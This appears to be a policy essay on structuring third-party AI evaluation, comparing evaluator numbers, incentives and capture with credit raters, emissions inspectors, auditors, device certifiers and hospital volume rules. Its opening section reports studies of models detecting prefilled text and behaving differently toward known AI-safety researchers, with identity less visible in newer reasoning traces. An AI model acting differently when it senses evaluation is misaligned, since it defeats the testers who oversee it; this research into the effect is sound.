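Some common methods may reveal to a model that it is being tested. Many safety tests, for example, insert text into a conversation as though the model had written it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, investigates whether models can detect this, because the results could be invalid if a model noticed the insertion and acted on it. Evaluators using the technique would then share this weakness, even if they had written their tests separately.

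The user's identity can matter as well. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce. The researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline requests.

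With the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would. The drop was 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Invented employees of the same organizations produced smaller drops. When the researchers tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

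These effects are far too small to show that models hide dangerous abilities from evaluators, and Zhong and colleagues say the behavior was not obviously harmful in the situations they tested. But they point out that many alignment tests use made-up names and companies, so they could miss behavior that appears only with real people. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all work in AI safety, so a model that recognized their staff might behave unusually with all three. Their agreement that the model was safe would then be weaker evidence than it seemed.

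Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect this. The user's identity appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces in the cross-model test, but in fewer than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't help anticipate new problems. The two approaches would at least have different weaknesses if used together.

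### Making a few testers differ

A small group of specialists can get some of the benefits of a large and varied field if its members deliberately work in different ways. A developer or regulator could ask for several kinds of difference:

- One evaluator could test the model's behavior, another could look inside it with interpretability tools, and a third could search the training data and records of internal use.
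- Each could write its own test tasks and use an AI agent built on a different company's model.
- Some tests could run through ordinary users' accounts, with their consent, so that the model doesn't always see an AI researcher's name or an evaluator's usual setup.
- The evaluators could write down their findings before seeing each other's, since an early discussion may lead everyone to follow the same idea.

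Changing the setup matters because a test may miss a fault that a slightly different one would reveal. Anthropic warned in a 2026 study that differences in failure rates between models might partly reflect whether its researchers had happened to find a version of the scenario that made each model fail.

Using different methods gives evaluators a second chance to catch a fault only if they look for the same kind of fault. OpenAI's four outside assessors have different specialties, but each has its own assignment. If METR alone searches a training run for misbehavior, the other three are unlikely to catch what it misses there. A developer with a limited budget has to decide how many questions to have examined, and how many of those to give to more than one specialist for a more reliable answer.

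The planted-fault trial described earlier could show which evaluators complement each other. Suppose evaluator A misses 20 of 100 planted faults. Evaluator B misses 25, including 18 that A missed, while evaluator C misses 40, including only five that A missed. B finds more faults than C, but A and B together find 82, while A and C together find 95. A regulator who hired the two evaluators with the best individual scores would therefore choose the worse pair. The trial would need enough planted faults of each kind to be sure that the difference was not luck.

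### The cost in false alarms

Each additional tester may also report faults that don't exist. If *n* testers each have a false-alarm rate *f*, and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one reports a fault in a sound model is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a rate of 10%, five testers would raise at least one false alarm on 41% of sound models.

One remedy is to accept a fault only when most testers report it. The table compares the two rules for the earlier mix of easy and hard faults and a specialist with a 5% false-alarm rate.

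| Who reports | Faults found | Sound models wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| One occasional tester | 40% | 10% |
| Any of five occasional testers | 61% | 41% |
| At least three of the five | 45% | 0.9% |
| One specialist | 80% | 5% |

The majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also rejects almost every report of a hard fault. Each of the five occasional testers finds a hard fault 5% of the time, so the chance that at least three find the same one is about 0.1%. Eckhardt and Lee noticed the same problem in software. When most programs would get an input wrong, adding more programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority vote is therefore a poor way to look for rare and subtle dangers, because the one tester who reports a fault may be right.

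Testers probably share some false alarms too, because the same odd passage in a model's reasoning can mislead several of them. If so, the 41% is too high, but agreement between testers is weaker evidence that a fault is real. A better rule is to have a separate team try to reproduce any reported fault, even if only one tester reports it. The tester would need to supply the model version, settings and full record of the test. The team could dismiss many false alarms quickly, without discarding a real fault just because the other testers had missed it.

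## Weigh client pressure, bottlenecks and single points of failure

A tester who finds a fault still has to report it, and may lose the client by doing so. The number of testers affects how easily a client can find a more lenient one, how long developers wait for a test, and how much damage follows when a tester fails or misbehaves.

### When clients can shop for leniency

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how the older agencies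 responded.

As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond prices. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

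Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch expanded as elsewhere, which suggests that Fitch did not simply expand where defaults were already hard to predict. Its share also did not follow growth in borrowing or profits. Becker and Milbourn suggest that borrowers may have shopped for good ratings, or that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a reputation for accuracy. Reputation seems the likelier explanation, because Moody's and S&P still rated almost every bond that Fitch did. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so an agency can be lenient for a long time before its reputation suffers. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since a fault they play down may never come to light.

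New competitors can push ratings up or down. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Regulatory pressure also made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

Car inspections provide more direct evidence of leniency, because drivers often care more about passing than about how much their cars pollute. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, that amounts to passing roughly one in 100 cars that should fail.

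Facilities that tested only company fleets, and so had no walk-in customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more nearby competitors. Competition also had little effect on results for newer cars, which were harder to manipulate. New facilities responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. The state fixes the price of a test, so a new facility can attract customers with an easy pass but not with a discount.

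The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that when a competitor entered, the pass rate for older cars at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, perhaps because firms wanted to become known for easy passes. Air pollution in these areas later rose by about 20%.

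Pass rates rose most where a firm had previously faced no competition, and each further competitor added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where many facilities already had plenty of rivals. Barahona and colleagues recommend having firms compete for the exclusive right to inspect in an area. Alternatively, the government could license several firms and assign each driver to one of them.

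If AI developers behave like Chilean drivers, adding a second evaluator could harm honesty more than adding a tenth. But Chilean drivers must have their cars inspected, while developers have mostly chosen whether to invite an outside evaluator. Even a sole evaluator may therefore feel pressure to be lenient if the developer can go without one.

### When testers are too few to punish

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world until 2002, when prosecutors charged it with obstructing the investigation of its client Enron, an energy company that had published false accounts. The firm's clients left, and it collapsed before the US Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

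The remaining four firms, the Big Four, audited companies that made 99% of sales by US public companies, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) reported that 82% of large companies felt they had at most three firms to choose from. Independence rules reduced the choice further, because a company can't hire an auditor that already does certain other work for it.

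Smaller audit firms were unlikely to give large companies more choice. More than 70% of these firms were not trying to win large clients, and about 90% of large companies cited the firms' lack of capacity as a reason not to consider them. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, however, the Big Four's share fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006. A profession can therefore have many firms competing for simple work even when very few can do the hardest work.

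A regulator may hesitate to punish a firm if losing it would leave too few others. In 2005, KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, admitted to fraud in selling tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. The attorney general said that convicting an organization could harm innocent workers and even the national economy. The American Antitrust Institute (2008) observed that authorities seemed reluctant to impose severe penalties on the Big Four. Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future* quotes a GAO warning about firms that believe they are "too few to fail" and so have less reason to be careful.

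Some people have proposed punishing the responsible partners rather than the firm, but others told GAO that this could weaken the firm's incentive to do good work.

It is less clear that concentration made audits worse. In 2008, GAO found no significant harm to audit quality, and many of the people it asked thought audits had improved, partly because of new laws. *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) compared 42 countries between 1999 and 2007. It treated accounts as more reliable when companies recognized losses promptly and when profits depended less on accounting judgments. Big Four clients had more reliable accounts in countries where the four firms together had a larger share of the market, but less reliable accounts where one or two of the four dominated the others.

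Francis and colleagues measured this dominance with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + *s*₄²

*H* is 0.25 if the four firms split the Big Four's business equally, and 0.52 if one has 70% and the others have 10% each. A regulator who only counts firms would not see the difference.

American studies have reached conflicting results. *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality*, by Kallapur and colleagues, found better accounts in cities where the audit market was more concentrated. Francis and colleagues describe a study by Boone and colleagues, which found that the Big Four gave clients more freedom to adjust profits to meet analysts' forecasts in cities where the four had a larger market share. All these studies use indirect signs of quality, as do those in the dispute over whether large firms do better audits. They give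 a regulator little reason to fear a group of four or five comparable AI evaluators, but some reason to worry if one becomes much larger than the rest.

### Pay and checks may matter more than numbers

Competition made car inspectors more lenient, while scarcity seems to have protected accounting firms from punishment. Both effects fit a simple calculation. A tester gains from leniency when

*s* × *F* > *q* × *L*

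where *F* is the value of the client's future work, *s* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing it, *q* is the chance that someone discovers the leniency, and *L* is what the tester then loses. The table uses invented figures, with future work worth $2 million.

| Situation | *s* | *q* | *L* | Expected gain from leniency | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few testers, which the regulator is willing to close | 10% | 10% | $5 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
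| Few testers, which the regulator can't afford to close | 10% | 10% | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Many testers, and clients choose | 50% | 10% | $5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Many testers, clients choose, frequent checks | 50% | 30% | $5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Many testers, and the regulator assigns them | 0% | 10% | $5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |

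Testers benefit more from leniency than from honesty in the second and third rows, one of which has few testers and the other many. A regulator can make honesty the better option for testers without changing how many there are, either by checking more of their work or by not letting clients choose their tester.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested both remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The state already limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught cheating could lose their licenses. Even so, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. Factories often paid less for an audit than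 the required sampling would have cost.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

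Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new system's incentives, so better auditors can't explain the result.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, and a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if no one repeated the measurements.

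An AI regulator could copy the central fund and the random assignment fairly easily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar fund, whose administrator would pay evaluators for reaching milestones but would not see their findings. Repeat checks would be harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat used the auditors' own methods and usually returned within a couple of weeks, whereas repeating an AI evaluation could take months and still miss the same fault. A regulator that repeated 20% of 30 evaluations a year would have to pay for six more. The Gujarat engineers also worked for colleges that did not compete with the auditors they checked. If only three organizations can do a difficult AI evaluation, the regulator may have to ask a competitor or a government institute to check it.

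Rewarding evaluators for each fault they catch could backfire. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models AI companies that behave more safely when they face a good auditor. Good auditors then find few violations, so they earn too little to justify investing in better methods. In the model, it works better to pay auditors every time unless there is evidence that they missed something they should have caught. The results did not change with around 10 auditors instead of the 50 in the main version, but having only about 10 AI companies weakened the benefit of the incentives.

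How testers are chosen, paid and checked therefore probably matters more for their honesty than how many there are. The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence because it randomized changes to those rules, although it covers only one industry's pollution in one Indian state. The number of testers still affects which rules will work, since random assignment needs at least two, and a threat to close one is credible only if others can take over its work.

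### Europe's shortage of device certifiers

Incentives can't help if nobody has time to do the test. The European Union had this problem with notified bodies, the private organizations that certify medical devices before companies may sell them. Manufacturers choose and pay their own certifiers, and national authorities license those certifiers.

In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It had never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

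The EU tightened its supervision of medical device certifiers in 2013. Joint teams from the European Commission and several countries began assessing them, and certifiers had to make unannounced visits. Some certifiers gave up the work or lost their licenses, and over several years the number fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. A stricter law, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, then required every certifier to qualify again. Only about 20 had done so when the law took effect in May 2021.

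Manufacturers needed to replace more than 20,000 old certificates. By October 2022, they had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new law and received about 2,000 certificates. Many applications took more than a year, and hospitals and manufacturers warned that useful devices might disappear from the market. In March 2023, the EU postponed the deadline for replacing old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. The number of qualified certifiers rose to about 50 in 2025, but manufacturers still complained of delays and high costs. In December 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and allowing more remote audits.

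The shortage of certifiers was only partly responsible for the delay. The new law also demanded more evidence for each device, and many manufacturers applied late. As a result, devices stayed on sale for years longer under certificates from the old system, which the EU had replaced because it was too weak. An AI regulator that licenses very few evaluators could face the same choice between holding up releases and waiving the test.

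Spare capacity matters as much as total capacity. Suppose developers release 30 models a year and three evaluators can each test 12, or 36 in total. If one evaluator closes, the other two can test only 24 models, and six go untested or wait until the next year. If fifteen evaluators share the same total capacity and one closes, the others can still test about 33. This advantage disappears if one event, such as a major donor withdrawing from the field, can close many small evaluators at once.

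### Money, access and friends

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that AI evaluators share a small set of funders, and that developers fund some of the evaluators who help test their models.

Brundage and colleagues advise audit firms not to rely heavily on any one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI audit firm might struggle to meet either limit because few companies develop frontier models. If five of them each provided the maximum, the firm would have to earn half its fees elsewhere under a 10% limit, or a quarter under a 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

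Such a limit favors large companies. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year for testing, that would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion revenue. But the contract could provide most of the testing unit's income, and the unit's managers might be very reluctant to lose it. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between audits and consulting.

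An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access. If a developer can decide who sees its next model, an evaluator that writes a critical report could lose future access, along with the staff and donors that access attracts. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover access, contingent pay and recusal, which means stepping aside because of a conflict of interest, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Brundage and colleagues add that standard contracts would make it harder for developers to find evaluators who accept weaker terms.

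Personal ties are another source of suspicion. Curi (2026) reported in a September Axios article, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics have also pointed to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR.

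METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. None of this shows that METR softened a finding. But readers already have to take redacted evidence on trust, so even the appearance of a conflict makes a report less useful.

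Accountants often have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between an audit firm and its client. Long waits could exclude many of the few people able to audit frontier AI. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks while someone else leads the audit. Banning auditors from owning shares in AI companies could also exclude many experts, because many own such shares and can't easily sell them if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

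These conflict-of-interest rules are easier to apply when there are many evaluators. If one has to step aside because of a marriage or a former job, a developer with ten alternatives can choose another. When there are only two or three evaluators in total, the regulator may have to accept the conflict or leave the model untested.

### Capture inside the developer's offices

Embedded evaluators work every day with the people whose work they judge, so they may be captured, meaning that they gradually adopt the interests of the company they oversee. They may come to share the company's assumptions about which risks matter, or hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like, and some may hope to work there later. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

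Bank supervisors have had this problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside large banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis it asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that staff were too deferential to the banks, and one staff member told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

Shorter stays should reduce the danger that testers form loyalties to a company, but they also leave less time to learn how the company and its systems work. Transluce will have little time for either in its six weeks at OpenAI. METR's team has not been at Anthropic long enough to show whether its judgments will change.

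Besides rotating its staff, an evaluator can give the final judgment to someone who doesn't work in the client's office. For example, METR could ask a colleague who has never worked at Anthropic to challenge each draft report. That colleague would need permission to see the same confidential evidence, and Anthropic would have to agree not to choose the reviewer.

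## Compare the rules that have concentrated hospital care

Researchers have often studied whether busy hospitals have better outcomes, but rarely the effects of deliberately sending them more patients. *Development of a core outcome set for studies on centralization* describes a review that searched more than 13,000 records for evidence on minimum volume standards and found only nine studies of their effects. The rules are well documented, though, and they differ most in what happens to a hospital that misses the minimum.

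| Kind of rule | Example | What happens to a hospital that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' advice | Leapfrog Group, United States, since 2000 | Employers advise their staff to go elsewhere |
| Voluntary pledge | Volume Pledge, United States, 2015 | Its own hospital network stops it from doing the operation |
| Legal minimum | Germany, since 2004 | It may not do the operation, and insurers don't pay for it |
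| Designated centers | Stroke care in London and Greater Manchester, since 2010 | Ambulances take patients to a chosen center instead |

### Advice and pledges in the United States

The Leapfrog Group, an association of large companies and public agencies that buy health care, set minimum volumes for several operations in 2000. *Minimum surgical volume to ensure 5‐year survival probability for six cancer sites* lists its standards as 20 operations a year for cancer of the esophagus or pancreas and 40 for lung cancer. By 2003 the group was advising 145 providers of health benefits with more than 34 million members, according to HealthDay (2003).

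Leapfrog told employers which hospitals met its standards, employers told their staff, and patients decided for themselves where to go. Leapfrog had no power to stop a hospital from performing surgery. John Birkmeyer, who led the large Medicare study of death rates described earlier, told HealthDay that smaller hospitals had an interest in opposing stronger measures because surgery was a main source of their profits.

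The Volume Pledge partly avoided this problem. In 2015, three hospital systems (Dartmouth-Hitchcock, Johns Hopkins and the University of Michigan) promised to bar their hospitals and surgeons from performing any of ten operations that they did too rarely. A system keeps the income when it moves a patient between its own hospitals. But the pledge binds only the systems that make it, and those with many low-volume hospitals have the least reason to join.

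Some surgery became more concentrated after 2000. Researchers used Medicare records to estimate how much this helped, studying more than 3.2 million patients who had one of eight operations between 1999 and 2008. Death rates fell for all eight operations. The researchers estimated how strongly deaths depended on hospital volume, then calculated how far the death rate would have fallen if every hospital had grown at the national rate. They credited the rest of the volume effect to concentration, the movement of patients to busier hospitals.

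| Operation | Share of the fall in death rate due to more patients nationwide | Share due to concentration | Total share due to volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic resection | 18% | 49% | 67% |
| Removal of the bladder | 17% | 20% | 37% |
| Removal of the esophagus | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Lung resection | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Aortic valve replacement | 6% | 3% | 9% |
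| Coronary bypass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even where concentration accounted for a large share of the fall in death rates, the gains were modest. The death rate in pancreatic surgery fell by 19%, and concentration alone reduced it by about 9%. In esophageal surgery, the death rate fell by 11%, and concentration reduced it by only 3% or 4%.

The biggest improvement, a 36% fall in the death rate for aneurysm repair, came mostly from the newer method of working from inside the artery. Bypass surgery became safer even though the average hospital was doing fewer of these operations. The number of patients dropped by a third, while the number of hospitals offering the operation rose from 1,073 to 1,195, perhaps because heart surgery is profitable. Checklists, better intensive care and programs that show surgeons their own results may explain much of the improvement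 across all eight operations.

It is also unclear how much of the concentration Leapfrog caused. In California, high-volume hospitals' share of pancreatic and esophageal surgery grew between 1990 and 2004, and bladder removals had been moving to busy teaching hospitals since the late 1980s. Leapfrog may have sped up a change that was already happening.

### Germany's legal minimums

German legislators decided on compulsory minimum volumes in 2002, and the first took effect in 2004. *Evaluating compulsory minimum volume standards in Germany* reports that these covered five kinds of treatment, including liver and kidney transplants. The Federal Joint Committee, the highest decision-making body in German health care, chooses the treatments and sets the minimums. It began cautiously, requiring five operations a year for complex surgery on the esophagus or pancreas, and raised this to ten in 2006.

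Many hospitals ignored the rule at first. *Volume-outcome relationship and minimum volume regulations in the German hospital sector* used records of all German hospital patients from 2005 to 2007. Depending on the treatment, between 5% and 75% of the hospitals providing it were below the minimum. Raising the minimums in 2006 did not noticeably change these shares.

Hospitals now need approval in advance. According to AOK's *Mindestmengen-Transparenzliste 2026*, each hospital submits evidence every year that it expects to reach the minimum. The health insurers' associations can reject the forecast if they have well-founded doubts, and they must decide by October 7 for the following year. AOK is a group of public insurers, so it helps enforce the rule it reports on.

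The rule seems to have more effect today. The Wissenschaftliches Institut der AOK's *Qualitätsmonitor*, updated in July 2026 with 2024 data, reports that new and higher minimums have reduced the number of hospitals doing certain operations and significantly raised the average number of cases at those that still do them. There was much less progress in steering cancer patients to hospitals certified by the German Cancer Society, and payment does not depend on that certification in the same way.

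AOK-Bundesverband's *Online-Karte der AOK zeigt erstmals Effekte neuer Mindestmengen für Darmkrebs-Operationen* (2026) lists the hospitals that qualify under new minimum volumes for bowel cancer surgery. In 2027, 652 hospitals will be allowed to operate on colon cancer and 456 on rectal cancer. Concentration is still strongest in pancreatic surgery.

Some closures have other causes. Rheinisches Ärzteblatt's *Vorgaben des G-BA zeigen Wirkung* (2025) reported that 71 hospital sites would stop doing total knee replacements, but 55 of them were in North Rhine-Westphalia, where a separate state reform had set quality requirements.

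The committee keeps adding treatments and raising the minimums. For babies born weighing less than 1,250 grams, the minimum rose from 14 cases a year to 20 in 2023 and 25 in 2024. In June 2026 the committee set a minimum of 20 planned stomach cancer operations per site (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *G-BA legt Mindestmenge für Magenkrebs-Operationen fest*, 2026). In 2023, 705 sites did at least one of these operations. The new minimum applies only from 2031, which gives hospitals more than four years to adjust.

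#### What happened when Germany suspended a minimum

Germany had required hospitals to do at least 50 knee replacements a year since 2006. Because of a court case, the committee suspended the rule in October 2011 and restored it in 2015, which created an unplanned experiment. de Cruppé, Ortwein and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of suspending minimum volume requirements for knee arthroplasty on hospitals*, followed 1,055 hospitals through most of this period.

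Between 2010 and 2014, the number of these hospitals doing fewer than 50 knee replacements rose from 103 to 262. Of the 159 additional hospitals, 98 had previously met the minimum and 61 had not been doing the operation. The share of patients treated at hospitals below the minimum rose from 2% to nearly 6%.

The total number of operations across Germany also changed, falling from 146,747 in 2010 to 127,192 in 2013, then rising to 148,160 in 2017, after the rule had returned. de Cruppé and colleagues concluded that hospitals had mainly adjusted their own caseloads instead of sending patients to each other. A hospital with 45 cases in November has a reason to find the five more it needs to meet the minimum, and some of those patients may not need a knee replacement.

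That explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the change. The hospitals in the study did about 16,300 fewer operations in 2014 than in 2010. If the 98 hospitals that dropped below 50 accounted for the whole decline, their annual totals would have fallen by an average of 167 operations. Many of the lost operations must therefore have come from hospitals that were well above the minimum and had no need to pad their numbers. A change in how hospitals recorded knee replacements also explains about half of the first year's fall.

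Hospitals that did fewer than 50 operations scored slightly better on whether the patient's condition justified the operation. This is consistent with busier hospitals operating too readily, but the differences were small and the scores did not account for differences between patients. de Cruppé and colleagues suggest a much higher minimum, because a hospital that needs 50 extra patients is more likely to stop offering the operation than one that needs five.

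#### Exemptions and a constitutional challenge

A German state can ask to exempt a hospital when closing a department would leave people without care nearby, but the insurers must agree. A legal opinion from the social ministry of Baden-Württemberg, one of the states, argues that this veto is unconstitutional. The opinion accepts that quantity and quality are linked in the care of premature babies.

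In 2025, Baden-Württemberg, Schleswig-Holstein and Saxony-Anhalt went to the Federal Constitutional Court to challenge the minimum for premature babies and the increase from 22 to 40 a year in the minimum for stem cell transplants from donors (das krankenhaus, 2025). They argued that planning hospitals is the states' job, and that a national committee looks at one treatment at a time while a state has to provide hospital care for a whole region. The committee's chairman, Josef Hecken, replied that the minimums save lives and that quality is not negotiable.

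The German Hospital Federation supports minimums as a way to stop hospitals from doing difficult operations only occasionally. But it wanted a quick ruling, because a closed department is hard to reopen even if the court later finds the rule unlawful.

### Designated centers in Ontario and England

A health authority can also choose which hospitals will provide a treatment, instead of setting a minimum number of patients that hospitals must reach. It helps to estimate the benefit first. Researchers estimated it for Ontario using the records of the 31,632 patients in Urbach and Baxter's study, who had surgery between 1994 and 1999. They compared the busiest hospitals, which treated a quarter of the patients, with all the others. After adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses, they calculated how many deaths the province would avoid each year if everyone had the same risk as patients at the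 busiest hospitals.

| Operation | Deaths avoided a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of an unruptured aortic aneurysm | 14 | 1 to 25 |
| Whipple procedure | 6 | 1 to 11 |
| Removal of the esophagus | 4 | 0 to 9 |
| Major lung surgery for cancer | 1 | −10 to 13 |
| Bowel cancer surgery | −17 | −36 to 3 |

About 268 patients a year died after these operations. Concentrating the first four would have saved 25 of them, but concentrating bowel surgery as well would have reduced the gain to 8. These estimates assume that the busy hospitals cause the difference in death rates, that new patients there would do as well as existing ones, and that every patient could get there. All three assumptions may make concentration look better than it is.

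American estimates were far larger. By one estimate, following Leapfrog's advice would have saved 2,581 lives a year. The United States has many more people, and its care was also less concentrated to begin with. In 1991, a quarter of American hospitals that treated heart attacks also offered bypass surgery or angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon), compared with only 3% in Ontario.

Ontario later concentrated lung cancer surgery, and the results were close to the forecast. After the change, hospital stays shortened by 7% a year and patients traveled 4% farther each year, according to The ASCO Post. Deaths also fell, but UHN, a Toronto hospital network, says they were already falling before the policy. Among patients aged 70 or older, the odds of death fell significantly faster than before, by 20% a year. That could be a real benefit for frailer patients, but a result for one age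 group is more likely to be due to chance than a result for all patients.

#### Two ways to reorganize stroke care

London and Greater Manchester both reorganized stroke care in 2010, with different rules about who went to a specialist unit. London reduced the number of hospitals receiving new stroke patients from 30 to eight. *Hyper-Acute Stroke Systems of Care and Workflow* says planners chose the eight for their ability to provide good stroke care and for their location, so that nobody would be more than 30 minutes from one. The units are open at all hours. Patients stay for up to three days, then go home or to one of 24 local stroke units.

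Greater Manchester sent stroke patients to its three specialist units only if they arrived within four hours of their first symptoms. Everyone else went to one of ten district hospitals. Two of the three specialist units opened only during the day on weekdays. The four-hour limit applied to treatment with clot-dissolving drugs, but specialist units also offer faster brain scans, closer monitoring and checks on whether a patient can swallow safely, which can help people who arrive later.

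*Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas* (Morris, Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) reports that 93% of London's stroke patients went to a specialist unit, compared with 39% in Greater Manchester. In London, the share of patients who died within 90 days fell by 1.1 percentage points more than elsewhere in England. In Greater Manchester, hospital stays became shorter, but there was no effect on deaths.

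In 2015 Greater Manchester dropped the four-hour limit and extended the two units' hours. The share of patients who went to a specialist unit rose to 86%. Morris and colleagues compared the change in deaths there with the change in the rest of England outside London, so as not to credit the reorganization with improvements that were happening everywhere:

(22.7% − 19.6%) − (23.3% − 21.3%) = 1.1 percentage points.

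After adjustment for differences between patients, the margin of error for the effect on deaths among all Greater Manchester stroke patients just included zero. Among those treated at specialist units, the death rate fell by 1.8 percentage points more than elsewhere, or about 69 fewer deaths a year. This second estimate may be too high because the records did not include stroke severity. If people who arrive late tend to have milder strokes, admitting them would lower a unit's death rate without any improvement in care.

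Comparing the two cities suggests that getting more of the right patients to specialist centers matters more than having fewer centers. Greater Manchester had only three specialist units but did not send most patients to them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it sent models to specialists only after developers found signs of danger, because the models that most need a specialist may be those whose faults the developer has missed.

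Volume can't explain all of the benefit in London, because the specialist units also had to provide expert staff and immediate brain scans 24 hours a day. A regulator could likewise require evaluators to have particular skills and equipment without asking how many cases they handle.

### The objections, applied to AI testing

#### Travel and unequal access

Distance is the most common objection to concentrating hospital care. In the Medicare study that HealthDay reported, three-quarters of patients who needed pancreatic or esophageal surgery could have reached a relatively high-volume hospital with less than 30 minutes of extra travel. But if only the busiest hospitals had been allowed to operate, more than half would have had to travel at least an hour longer. A quarter of patients already traveled past a busier hospital to reach the one they used.

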